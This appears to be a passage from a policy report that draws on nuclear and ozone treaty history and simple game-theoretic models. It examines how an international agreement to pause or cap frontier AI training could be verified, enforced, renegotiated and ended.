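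Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States did the same. According to the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026), the main reasons for the suspension were hostile American policy and American missile defences. Those defences had done Russia little harm when the United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2001, but they had since become one of Russia's complaints about New START.

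In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for at least another year if the United States did too. The American government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reports that Trump called that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension. The next day his under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026" (Le Poidevin, 2026). He also objected that New START had left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which far outnumber those of the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

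China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. A limit of 1,550 deployed warheads gave the United States parity with Russia, but if China deployed 600, the United States would have 28% fewer than Russia and China combined. Whether this matters is disputed. A country that only wants to deter attack needs enough warheads to survive a first strike, and American submarines carry hundreds that are very hard to destroy. A country that wants to be able to destroy both rivals' missiles on the ground needs more warheads as the number of targets grows.

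No new limits have replaced New START. American officials held talks with Russia in Geneva in February and planned to meet the Chinese the next day, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters* (2026). Russia said it would keep to the old limits if the United States did too, and it wants any new treaty to count British and French weapons. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed in a declaration, published as Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The declaration contains no limits and no timetable for negotiating any.

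China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the two larger powers make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat this condition in Shenzhen, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Trump said that China had asked the United States to cut 2,000 weapons in return for stopping its own build-up, and that this was hard for him. Daryl Kimball, the association's head, blames Trump for letting the treaty lapse without trying to replace it. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he calls the planned dialogue "useful but woefully insufficient" and proposes that the five main nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate.

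### How substitutes made a treaty stronger

The Montreal Protocol began with modest limits. In September 1987 its first signatories agreed to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosols, by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties decided to phase these chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the limits to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

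Compliance became cheaper over the same years. The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it could sell its customers substitutes instead. Suppose a substitute raises C from 2.5 to 3.0 in the running example and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. The gain from joining rises from 1.5 to 2.0, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 32% to 9%. The parties can then ask more of each other without making the agreement less stable.

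The parties could also tighten the limits quickly. A two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a chemical that the protocol already covers, and the decision binds every party without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The protocol also requires the parties to review the limits at least every four years, using new scientific and economic evidence.

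Developing countries had less reason to pay for a problem that richer ones had caused. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties set up a fund to cover their additional costs. The fund had $160 million for its first three years and would grow to $240 million if China and India joined, which both did. These payments and the restrictions on trade with non-members helped bring in every UN member state.

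Scholars disagree about whether the treaty led to the substitutes or became possible because of them. Those who emphasise business interests point out that DuPont had researched alternatives since the 1970s and stood to profit from a ban on a cheap product that anyone could make. Edward Parson's history of the protocol emphasises the treaty's expert panels, in which engineers from industry worked out how fast each use of CFCs could end. Their findings justified tighter limits, which created a market for more substitutes. These explanations are compatible, but only Parson's suggests that negotiators could start such a process before good substitutes existed.

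The Montreal Protocol has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell. The violation went undiscovered for more than five years, but the ozone layer was recovering slowly enough for the parties to stop the cheating before it did lasting damage.

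### Does high compliance mean that treaties work?

Most governments keep most of their treaties most of the time. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that we should expect this, because governments sign treaties that serve their interests, reconsidering every commitment takes time and effort, and officials generally feel bound by rules they have accepted. They attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, a lack of means to comply, or changes that take longer than planned. They therefore favoured clarifying the rules, sharing information and helping countries that fall short, and thought sanctions were costly to impose and seldom effective. Political scientists call this the managerial school.

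Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that governments also choose what to promise. If they expect to be unable to punish violations, they will sign only treaties they would have little reason to violate. High compliance may then show only that the treaties required little. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties usually create a stronger temptation to cheat, so Downs and his co-authors expect them to need stronger enforcement.

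In the running example, suppose that doubling the depth of an agreement doubles the gain from joining but quadruples the gain from undetected cheating.

| Depth | Gain from joining (C − R) | Gain from undetected cheating (T − C) | Detection chance that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.75 | 0.175 | 19% |
| Original | 1.5 | 0.7 | 32% |
| Double | 3.0 | 2.8 | 48% |

If inspectors have a 20% chance of catching a violation in time, the parties can keep only the shallow agreement. An observer would see perfect compliance with weak inspections, and might wrongly conclude that the same inspections would be enough for a deeper agreement.

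New START supports this criticism. When the treaty took effect in 2011, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads, already below the limit of 1,550 that it had seven years to reach. The United States had 1,800 and needed to remove 250. The treaty's larger benefit was probably its inspections and data exchanges, which Russia stopped while still keeping to the treaty's limits.

But a shallow treaty can become deeper, as the managerial school emphasises. The Montreal Protocol first asked countries for a 50% cut in CFCs and later for a complete phase-out. When Russia announced in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline, the other parties treated this mainly as a lack of means. They arranged funding to close its CFC factories, on conditions that included limits on its exports, and production ended in 2000. The episode also partly supports Downs and his co-authors, since the help was conditional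 and trade restrictions backed the treaty.

In 1983 the United States found a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty. It complained for years without withdrawing from the treaty. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar, which fits the managerial account, in which states resolve violations through discussion rather than punishment. But the United States had also said that it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood.

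The Montreal Protocol was also an unusually easy case. Barrett cites official American estimates that it would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion. Even if every other country had refused to act, the estimated benefits were $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost. The United States would therefore have gained by giving up CFCs alone, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. No government currently believes it would gain by giving up frontier AI alone.

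A good compliance record is therefore weak evidence that a strict AI pause would hold. If the United States and China fully complied with a cap well above anything they planned to train, they would show only that they could agree on something easy. They might still gain experience with inspections that would make a lower cap possible, if they gained it before the cap began to constrain them.

### What carries over to AI

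Open exit did more damage to these treaties than secret cheating. Japan left the Washington Treaty and the United States left the ABM Treaty under withdrawal clauses they had negotiated, and New START expired. Only the INF Treaty ended amid serious accusations of cheating, and even then the accused party said it wanted to stay. Better inspections would not have kept Japan or the United States in, because each had concluded that it would do better without limits. For AI, this suggests that governments should worry about the participation condition as much as about hidden data centres.

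Treaties on weapons that governments can count may exaggerate this pattern. Cheating is easier to hide in a laboratory than in a shipyard, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed, and banned AI research is more like laboratory work than shipbuilding.

Foreign navies could count cruisers under the Washington Naval Treaty but could not weigh them, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers were well over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. Similarly, counting AI chips does not show an inspector how capable the models running on them are.

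The growth of a country outside the agreement could also weaken an AI treaty. The INF Treaty and New START bound the United States and Russia while China built up its arsenal, and the limits became less attractive to the United States even where Russia complied. China would be a founding party to an AI agreement, and the outsider might be a country that nobody yet considers a competitor.

Countries would have far less time to respond under an AI agreement. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and the *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, so Japan's rivals had seven years to build fleets of their own. The forbidden training run in the earlier example takes 90 days. Even if a country gave six months' notice and waited for it to expire, the others would have only nine months before the new system was finished. A violation of an AI agreement that went unanswered for more than four years, as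 the Russian missile did, could be decisive.

None of the five treaties limited a technology that speeds up its own development. Battleships do not help design the next battleship, and permitted missiles do not make forbidden ones easier to build. The value of breaking out of those treaties changed mainly because of politics, new rivals or separate inventions. Permitted AI systems, however, might speed up a breakout, so the temptation to leave an AI agreement could grow even while every party complied and no outsider advanced.

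The Montreal Protocol offers more hope, but the comparison has a limit. Substitutes for CFCs cooled refrigerators just as well without harming the ozone layer, whereas the ability that makes an AI system valuable may also make it dangerous. Specialised systems for medicine or engineering could replace general-purpose systems for some uses, and AI companies that sold them might come to support a cap, as DuPont came to support a ban on CFCs. However, specialised systems would poorly serve a government that wants frontier AI for military advantage, because it values being more capable than its rival.

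## Which terms help an agreement survive changing payoffs?

Negotiators can choose terms that make an agreement less sensitive to changes in payoffs like those that led Japan and the United States to leave their treaties, though they cannot prevent such changes. Some terms let the parties adjust or suspend an agreement when a country's alternatives improve. Others reduce the gain from cheating, increase the gain from staying, or settle in advance how the limits will end.

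### Fixed terms and renegotiation

Governments often cannot tell in advance who will benefit most from an agreement. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) that governments can protect themselves against this uncertainty by signing for a limited time and renegotiating once they have seen the results.

Suppose A and B agree on caps that each expects to be worth 2.5 a year, without knowing which of them the caps will favour. One country ends up with 4.2 a year and the other with 0.8. Over ten years the unlucky country would get 8, compared with 10 from racing, so it would leave. If the parties instead return to an equal split of 2.5 each after two years, it would get 21.6 and have good reason to stay.

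In Koremenos's model, a short term is more attractive when the parties are very unsure who will gain, and a long one when negotiations are expensive. The parties also need a longer term if short-lived events obscure how the agreement itself distributes the gains. Her main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Countries such as Italy and West Germany did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever before they knew how this would affect their security and industry. The parties settled on 25 years, with a review every five, and made the treaty permanent in 1995.

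The great uncertainty about who would gain from an AI agreement favours a short duration. But countries would have to bargain again at each renewal, and they can improve their position by investing in data centres beforehand.

### Suspending the limits at a price

Many trade agreements have escape clauses, which let a government temporarily suspend an obligation, for example when a surge of imports threatens an industry. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, found that such clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable when governments cannot predict the political pressure they will face at home. But the penalty for using the clause must be large enough to keep governments from using it all the time, and small enough that they will use it rather than break the agreement.

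In the earlier example of a one-year crisis, where T rises from 3.2 to 5, any penalty between 0.7 and 1.5 for suspending the limits preserves the agreement. The penalty must exceed 0.7 because a country gains that much by suspending the limits in an ordinary year. In the crisis year it gains 2.5, and it will accept a penalty of up to 1.5 rather than end the agreement, because ending it would reduce its weighted future payoffs by 1.5. If T stays at 5, a country would accept such a penalty every year, and the limits would have no effect.

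The comparison with trade is weak in one respect, because a country keeps any system it trained during a suspension. An escape clause for AI could reasonably cover a delayed inspection or extra use of existing models, but it could hardly cover a forbidden training run.

### When an easy exit preserves a treaty

A country that withdraws openly, with enough notice for its rivals to restart their programmes, gets R instead of T, so it has reason to leave only if it prefers a race to the agreement. Allowing this kind of easy exit can preserve a treaty, because hesitant governments are more willing to join and a government that changes its mind has a lawful alternative to cheating.

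In the running example, an easy exit encourages a breakout when the notice period is so short that rivals have less than a 32% chance of responding in time. The parties can raise that chance by agreeing that one country's withdrawal will release all of them at the same time. The Washington Naval Treaty had such a term, and it ended for all its parties when Japan's notice expired.

Finke recommends that an AI agreement allow withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would need to be free to leave by then. Only about 28% of the 86 international agreements in a 2010 study he cites had shorter notice periods.

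This reasoning bases the notice period on how quickly a member may need to leave, not on how long the others need to respond. A departing country can also spend a year preparing before it gives notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993 and reversed the decision before the notice period expired, so the period left time for talks. But it withdrew in 2003 and now has nuclear weapons.

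Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the Washington Treaty. That treaty is an odd precedent, since Japan ended it by giving notice, as its terms allowed.

### Which agreement gives the first defector the least?

Even a good exit clause does little to prevent a country from secretly breaking the agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a proposed security processor that would sit beside each AI chip. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed, or stop the chip from doing forbidden work. They ask under which kind of agreement defecting first would least improve a country's chance of winning the race.

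In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 and winning a race is worth *v*. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *r*. Losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the first defector wins with probability *f*. Cheating therefore does not pay as long as

*v*(1 − *r*)*f* < 1.

The table gives the highest chance of winning, *f*, at which the agreement still holds.

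| Value of winning (*v*) | 10% risk of catastrophe | 25% risk | 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 89% | No limit |
| 2 | 56% | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 37% | 44% | 56% |

Two equal countries that restart a race together each have a 50% chance of winning. If the limit is below 50%, even immediate detection is not enough to preserve the agreement.

Aarne and Petrie consider the case with a limit of 74% reasonable, and think fast detection could plausibly keep a defector's chances below that. They also write that cooperation is stable for any *f* once the risk exceeds 1/*v*, but their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*v*. When *v* is 1.5, that is 33% instead of 67%. A more important weakness, which they acknowledge, is that governments would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.4, the limit would drop from 74% to 65%.

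The processors can be used in two ways. In a verification agreement, they only report what the chips do. If one country cheats, the other can switch its own data centres to forbidden training as soon as it finds out, which keeps *f* close to 50%.

In a ruleset agreement, chips are built to block forbidden work, and their rules can be changed only after all or most of the parties have signed the new ones cryptographically. This gives the parties shared control over one another's data centres. No country can suddenly abandon the limits, because it would first have to make new chips without the locks. But if a country secretly finds a way around the locks, its rivals' chips remain locked. Suppose inspectors have a 60% chance of detecting the breakout in time, and a rival then has a 50% chance of unlocking its own chips in time. The chance of an effective response is 30%, slightly less than the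 32% needed to deter cheating in the running example.

Aarne and Petrie think verification agreements would probably be more stable than a ruleset. They would favour a ruleset if a country could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, but they did not find that plausible in 2025. A ruleset also protects against a sudden collapse of the agreement, when both countries might turn all their chips to forbidden training at once.

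Neither design is ready. Existing security chips are too vulnerable, and Aarne and Petrie think suspicious governments might insist on a new joint design. Each side could also supply its own processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. This might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10%. Inspectors would still have to watch the factories. If they took apart one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of a thousand fakes.

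The processors would also do nothing about AI chips that buyers already own.

### Chips that can run models but not train them

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run a finished model but cannot efficiently perform some of the operations that training requires. Two of the researchers told Nautilus that the chips could also block any model that had not passed safety tests.

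Under the proposal, people could keep using existing models, so C would fall less than under a ban on AI chips. A country that wanted to break out would first have to gather or make enough training chips, which would lower T.

The plan relies on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that governments could halt production at factories they cannot monitor, and that nobody can secretly build a factory for frontier chips today. A violation would also have to be very large at first. William Fithian, who co-wrote the proposal, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months.

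Existing chips are the main difficulty here too. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the authors concede that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census of these chips. Fithian expects tax and sales records to reveal most of them. This should work for companies, but a government can hide the records of its own purchases. Fithian also says that the tools for checking what existing chips do are still in development.

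Better training methods would make the remaining chips more dangerous. If training efficiency tripled every year, after five years about 400 chips could do a training run that originally took 100,000. Even if the pause slowed efficiency growth to a factor of 1.5 a year, about 1,700 chips would be enough after ten years, and inspectors might miss a cluster of that size. The three authors accept that the length of the pause depends on how fast efficiency improves.

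A long pause could also leave honest countries unable to respond to one that cheats. The same problem could arise under an even stricter plan, in which governments dismantle the chip supply chain. According to a comment in a LessWrong discussion of Kokotajlo's scenario, *AI 2040*, a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little in a world full of computing power, but might gain a real strategic advantage in a world with almost none. A hardwired pause would leave plenty of chips for running models but few for training them, so a breakout might become harder to carry out but more valuable to whoever managed it. One proposal is to keep some training chips in internationally governed research centres, which could also give the parties a way to restart if they could agree in advance on when to allow it.

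The economic costs are uncertain. The three authors warn that the companies whose models passed the tests could become monopolists. Some inference-only chips have a single model built into their circuits, so they become obsolete whenever the parties allow a better model. These chips are poorly suited to a cap that the parties plan to raise every year.

### Spending now to make compliance easier later

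Money spent on inference-only chips could strengthen an agreement even if it earned a poor return. Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2019) study a similar effect in *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements*, which models countries that repeatedly choose how much to pollute and which technologies to invest in. If governments are too impatient for the threat of a breakdown to deter cheating, the best agreement requires them to invest more in clean technology than its cost would otherwise justify. Once a country has built wind farms, it has less to gain by burning coal. The agreement also requires them to invest less in technologies that make pollution more profitable.

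In the running example, suppose that each country pays 0.4 in advance for inference-only data centres. These raise C by 0.3, because they make permitted AI cheaper, and lower T by 0.2, because they replace chips that the country could have used for a breakout. The 0.3 gain in C is less than the 0.4 cost. But a government considering cheating has already spent the money, so it compares a C of 2.8 with a T of 3.0, and a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter it, down from 32%. If the countries could not have kept the agreement without the data centres, each gets 2.4 after the cost, instead of 1.0 from a race.

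Such investments help only if the other side can see them and they are hard to reverse. If a country could convert its inference-only data centres back to training within a month, having them would be weak evidence that it intended to keep the agreement.

The model also implies that countries should invest less in adapting to pollution, because a country that can live with pollution has less to fear if the agreement breaks down. For AI, this would mean, for example, weaker defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks. Few governments would accept that, and the case for it is weaker than with pollution. Good defences give a country less to fear from a race, which raises R, but they also reduce what a rival could gain from a breakout.

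### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader can make the agreement more valuable to a follower by sharing technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two countries that may invest in AI research in every period. Research sometimes leads to useful discoveries and sometimes causes accidents that harm both countries. One discovery will turn out to be transformative, and the country that makes it first gains a lasting advantage.

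In the cooperative equilibrium, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so its lead stays the same. The follower gets better technology without paying for research, and the leader can be sure of making the transformative discovery first. If either breaks the bargain, both race. The bargain prevents a race, but the leader continues its research until it makes that discovery.

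The gap between the two countries determines whether the bargain works. In one numerical example, research has in each period a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative. After a transformative discovery, the winner gains 1 in every period and the loser loses 4.

| Leader's lead | What happens |
|---|---|
| One discovery | The follower races, because it has a good chance of overtaking |
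| Two discoveries | Both keep the bargain |
| Three or more | The leader stops sharing, because the follower is too weak a threat |

If the loser of a race loses only 1 per period instead of 4, the bargain fails whatever the gap between leader and follower. The follower would accept it at any gap, but the leader has too little to fear from a race to keep paying for the follower's restraint.

This narrow range appears only when ordinary AI discoveries are moderately valuable. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up anyway, and if they are worth too much, both countries race whatever the gap. The bargain could therefore fail as AI becomes more useful in everyday work, even if the lead and the danger stay the same.

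Sharing technology can sustain an agreement where cash payments would fail. If the leader pays the follower to stay out of the race, the leader's advantage keeps growing until the follower can no longer threaten to race, and then the leader stops paying. The follower expects this, so it refuses the deal or leaves before that point. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. Letting the follower use the leader's models over the internet would be safer for the leader, but would not preserve the follower's threat to race.

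Nobody knows how to convert discoveries in the model into months of real progress, so we cannot use it to judge whether the American lead over China is in the right range. China already gets much of the benefit of American research by copying it, which leaves the United States with less to offer. Stopping the leaks would make an American offer more valuable to China, but the wider lead would also give the United States less reason to make one.

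Stafford and Trager's historical case is the NPT, which promised countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries are capable of building such weapons, and nine have them. Alliances also explain part of this gap, and some studies associate civilian nuclear help with a greater likelihood of weapons programmes. The effect of sharing technology depends heavily on what the leader shares. In the running example, if the technology raises the follower's C by 0.3 and changes nothing else, the chance of detection needed to deter the follower falls from 32% to 18%. If the same technology also raises the follower's T by 0.6, the required chance rises to 36%. Medical or industrial applications are therefore safer to share than training methods.

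### How should the limits end?

Finke reviewed the exit rules of eight earlier agreements, including the NPT and the ABM Treaty. None of the agreements defined when it would have achieved its purpose and could end. Defining that point matters more for AI, because most governments will want the benefits of stronger systems once they consider them safe.

A fixed date for relaxing the limits is easy to verify but has no connection to whether AI has become safe. Conditions based on safety are more accurate but easier to dispute. If the parties agreed to relax the limits after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. An expert council could judge the risk, but governments might not accept its verdict.

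Finke suggests a five-year term, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties cannot agree on them by then, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The Vienna Convention of 1985 took a similar approach, with countries agreeing to study the ozone layer before committing to any cuts, but under Finke's proposal the limits would apply from the start. The proposal's weakness is that a country that wants to race can reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension.

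The prospect of renewal also affects whether countries comply in the final year. If cheating in that year would rule out an extension, a country compares the gain from cheating, T − C, with the chance of an extension multiplied by what the extension is worth. The table gives the lowest chance of an extension at which a country still complies, if it values a payoff next year at 90% of the same payoff this year.

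| Length of the extension | T = 3.2 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 52% | Never enough |
| Two years | 27% | 97% |
| Five years | 13% | 45% |

These figures assume that both countries would comply until the extended agreement ends, which requires some prospect of cooperation afterward. Finke's two-year extension would be enough with the original payoffs but would do little after a large rise in the value of a breakout. The parties could instead renew the agreement every year so that five years always remained. If one side refused to renew, the other would have years of warning, but the incentive to comply during those years would be weaker.

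The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how known end dates can make an agreement politically vulnerable. *AI breakout time* uses the deal as a model for an AI pause because the deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. But some of its main limits would have expired after ten years and others after fifteen. Critics argued that Iran could simply wait, and Trump cited the end dates as one reason for withdrawing the United States in 2018.

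Countries can also prepare for an agreement's end without breaking any rule. Finke notes that developers who do not expect a renewal could use the final months to prepare for faster development. Chips that have piled up during a pause make this more dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single developer that pauses for 12 months while its computing power keeps growing, which lets it catch up afterwards. A pause at the start adds 0.028 to the model's measure of accumulated risk during the wait but reduces later risk by 0.201. A pause that starts after month 12.8 increases the total risk. The model assumes that risk grows only in proportion to the speed of development. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, the rush after a pause could cancel out more of its benefit.

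### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, combines several of these terms. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, present it as a recommendation and not a prediction. They think that without such a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* describes the following schedule:

- In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop developing new models but keep using existing ones. Most other countries join by 2030.
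- From 2030 to 2035 the parties let AI improve in stages, up to the level of top human experts.
- From 2035 to 2039 they hold AI at that level while researchers work on making it reliably safe.
- From 2040 they relax the limits, provided that they have confirmed that it is safe to do so.

The plan tries to make staying in the agreement very attractive. In the scenario, AI replaces about 85% of human labour by 2035, the economy doubles every year, and the US government pays each citizen about $1 million a year. The plan also spreads computing power and robots to other countries. The scenario assumes the plan works, so these figures are weak evidence of what a government could expect when it signs.

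Plan A in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also tries to reduce the value of cheating. It makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, so a secret project would gain less from a small lead. It also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which a country that broke out would put its own data centres at risk. This threat has the same problems as sabotage, and the narrower gap between the leading countries leaves less time to respond. The five-year hold from 2035 would have to last more than three times as long as Gan's baseline pause.

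The parties relax the limits only once they have confirmed safety, so 2040 is a target, not an expiry date. This makes it harder for a country to plan a breakout for just before the limits end. But a country that sees safety research going well can still guess that the end is near, and one that doubts the research will ever succeed may stop waiting. Raising the permitted level in small steps would reduce the gain from moving first at any one step.

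### Matching the terms to the shifts

| What changes | Terms that help | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One country's race payoff (R) rises | Renegotiation at fixed dates, or exit with enough notice for the others to restart | Countries build up their capacity before each date |
| The breakout payoff (T) rises for a short time | A costly escape clause | Anything trained during a suspension remains |
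| T rises permanently | Security processors, shared control or inference-only chips | Years of preparation, and honest countries may be slow to restart |
| The cooperation payoff (C) falls | Technology sharing, matched safety research or side payments | Shared technology may help a breakout, and payments may stop |
| Cheating becomes harder to detect | Lower compute thresholds and more monitoring | Complying countries give up more and pay more |
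| A country outside the agreement catches up | Withdrawal at short notice | A member may use the outsider as a pretext |
| The end of the agreement approaches | Long or rolling extensions, and gradual relaxation tied to safety | The parties have to agree on what counts as safe |
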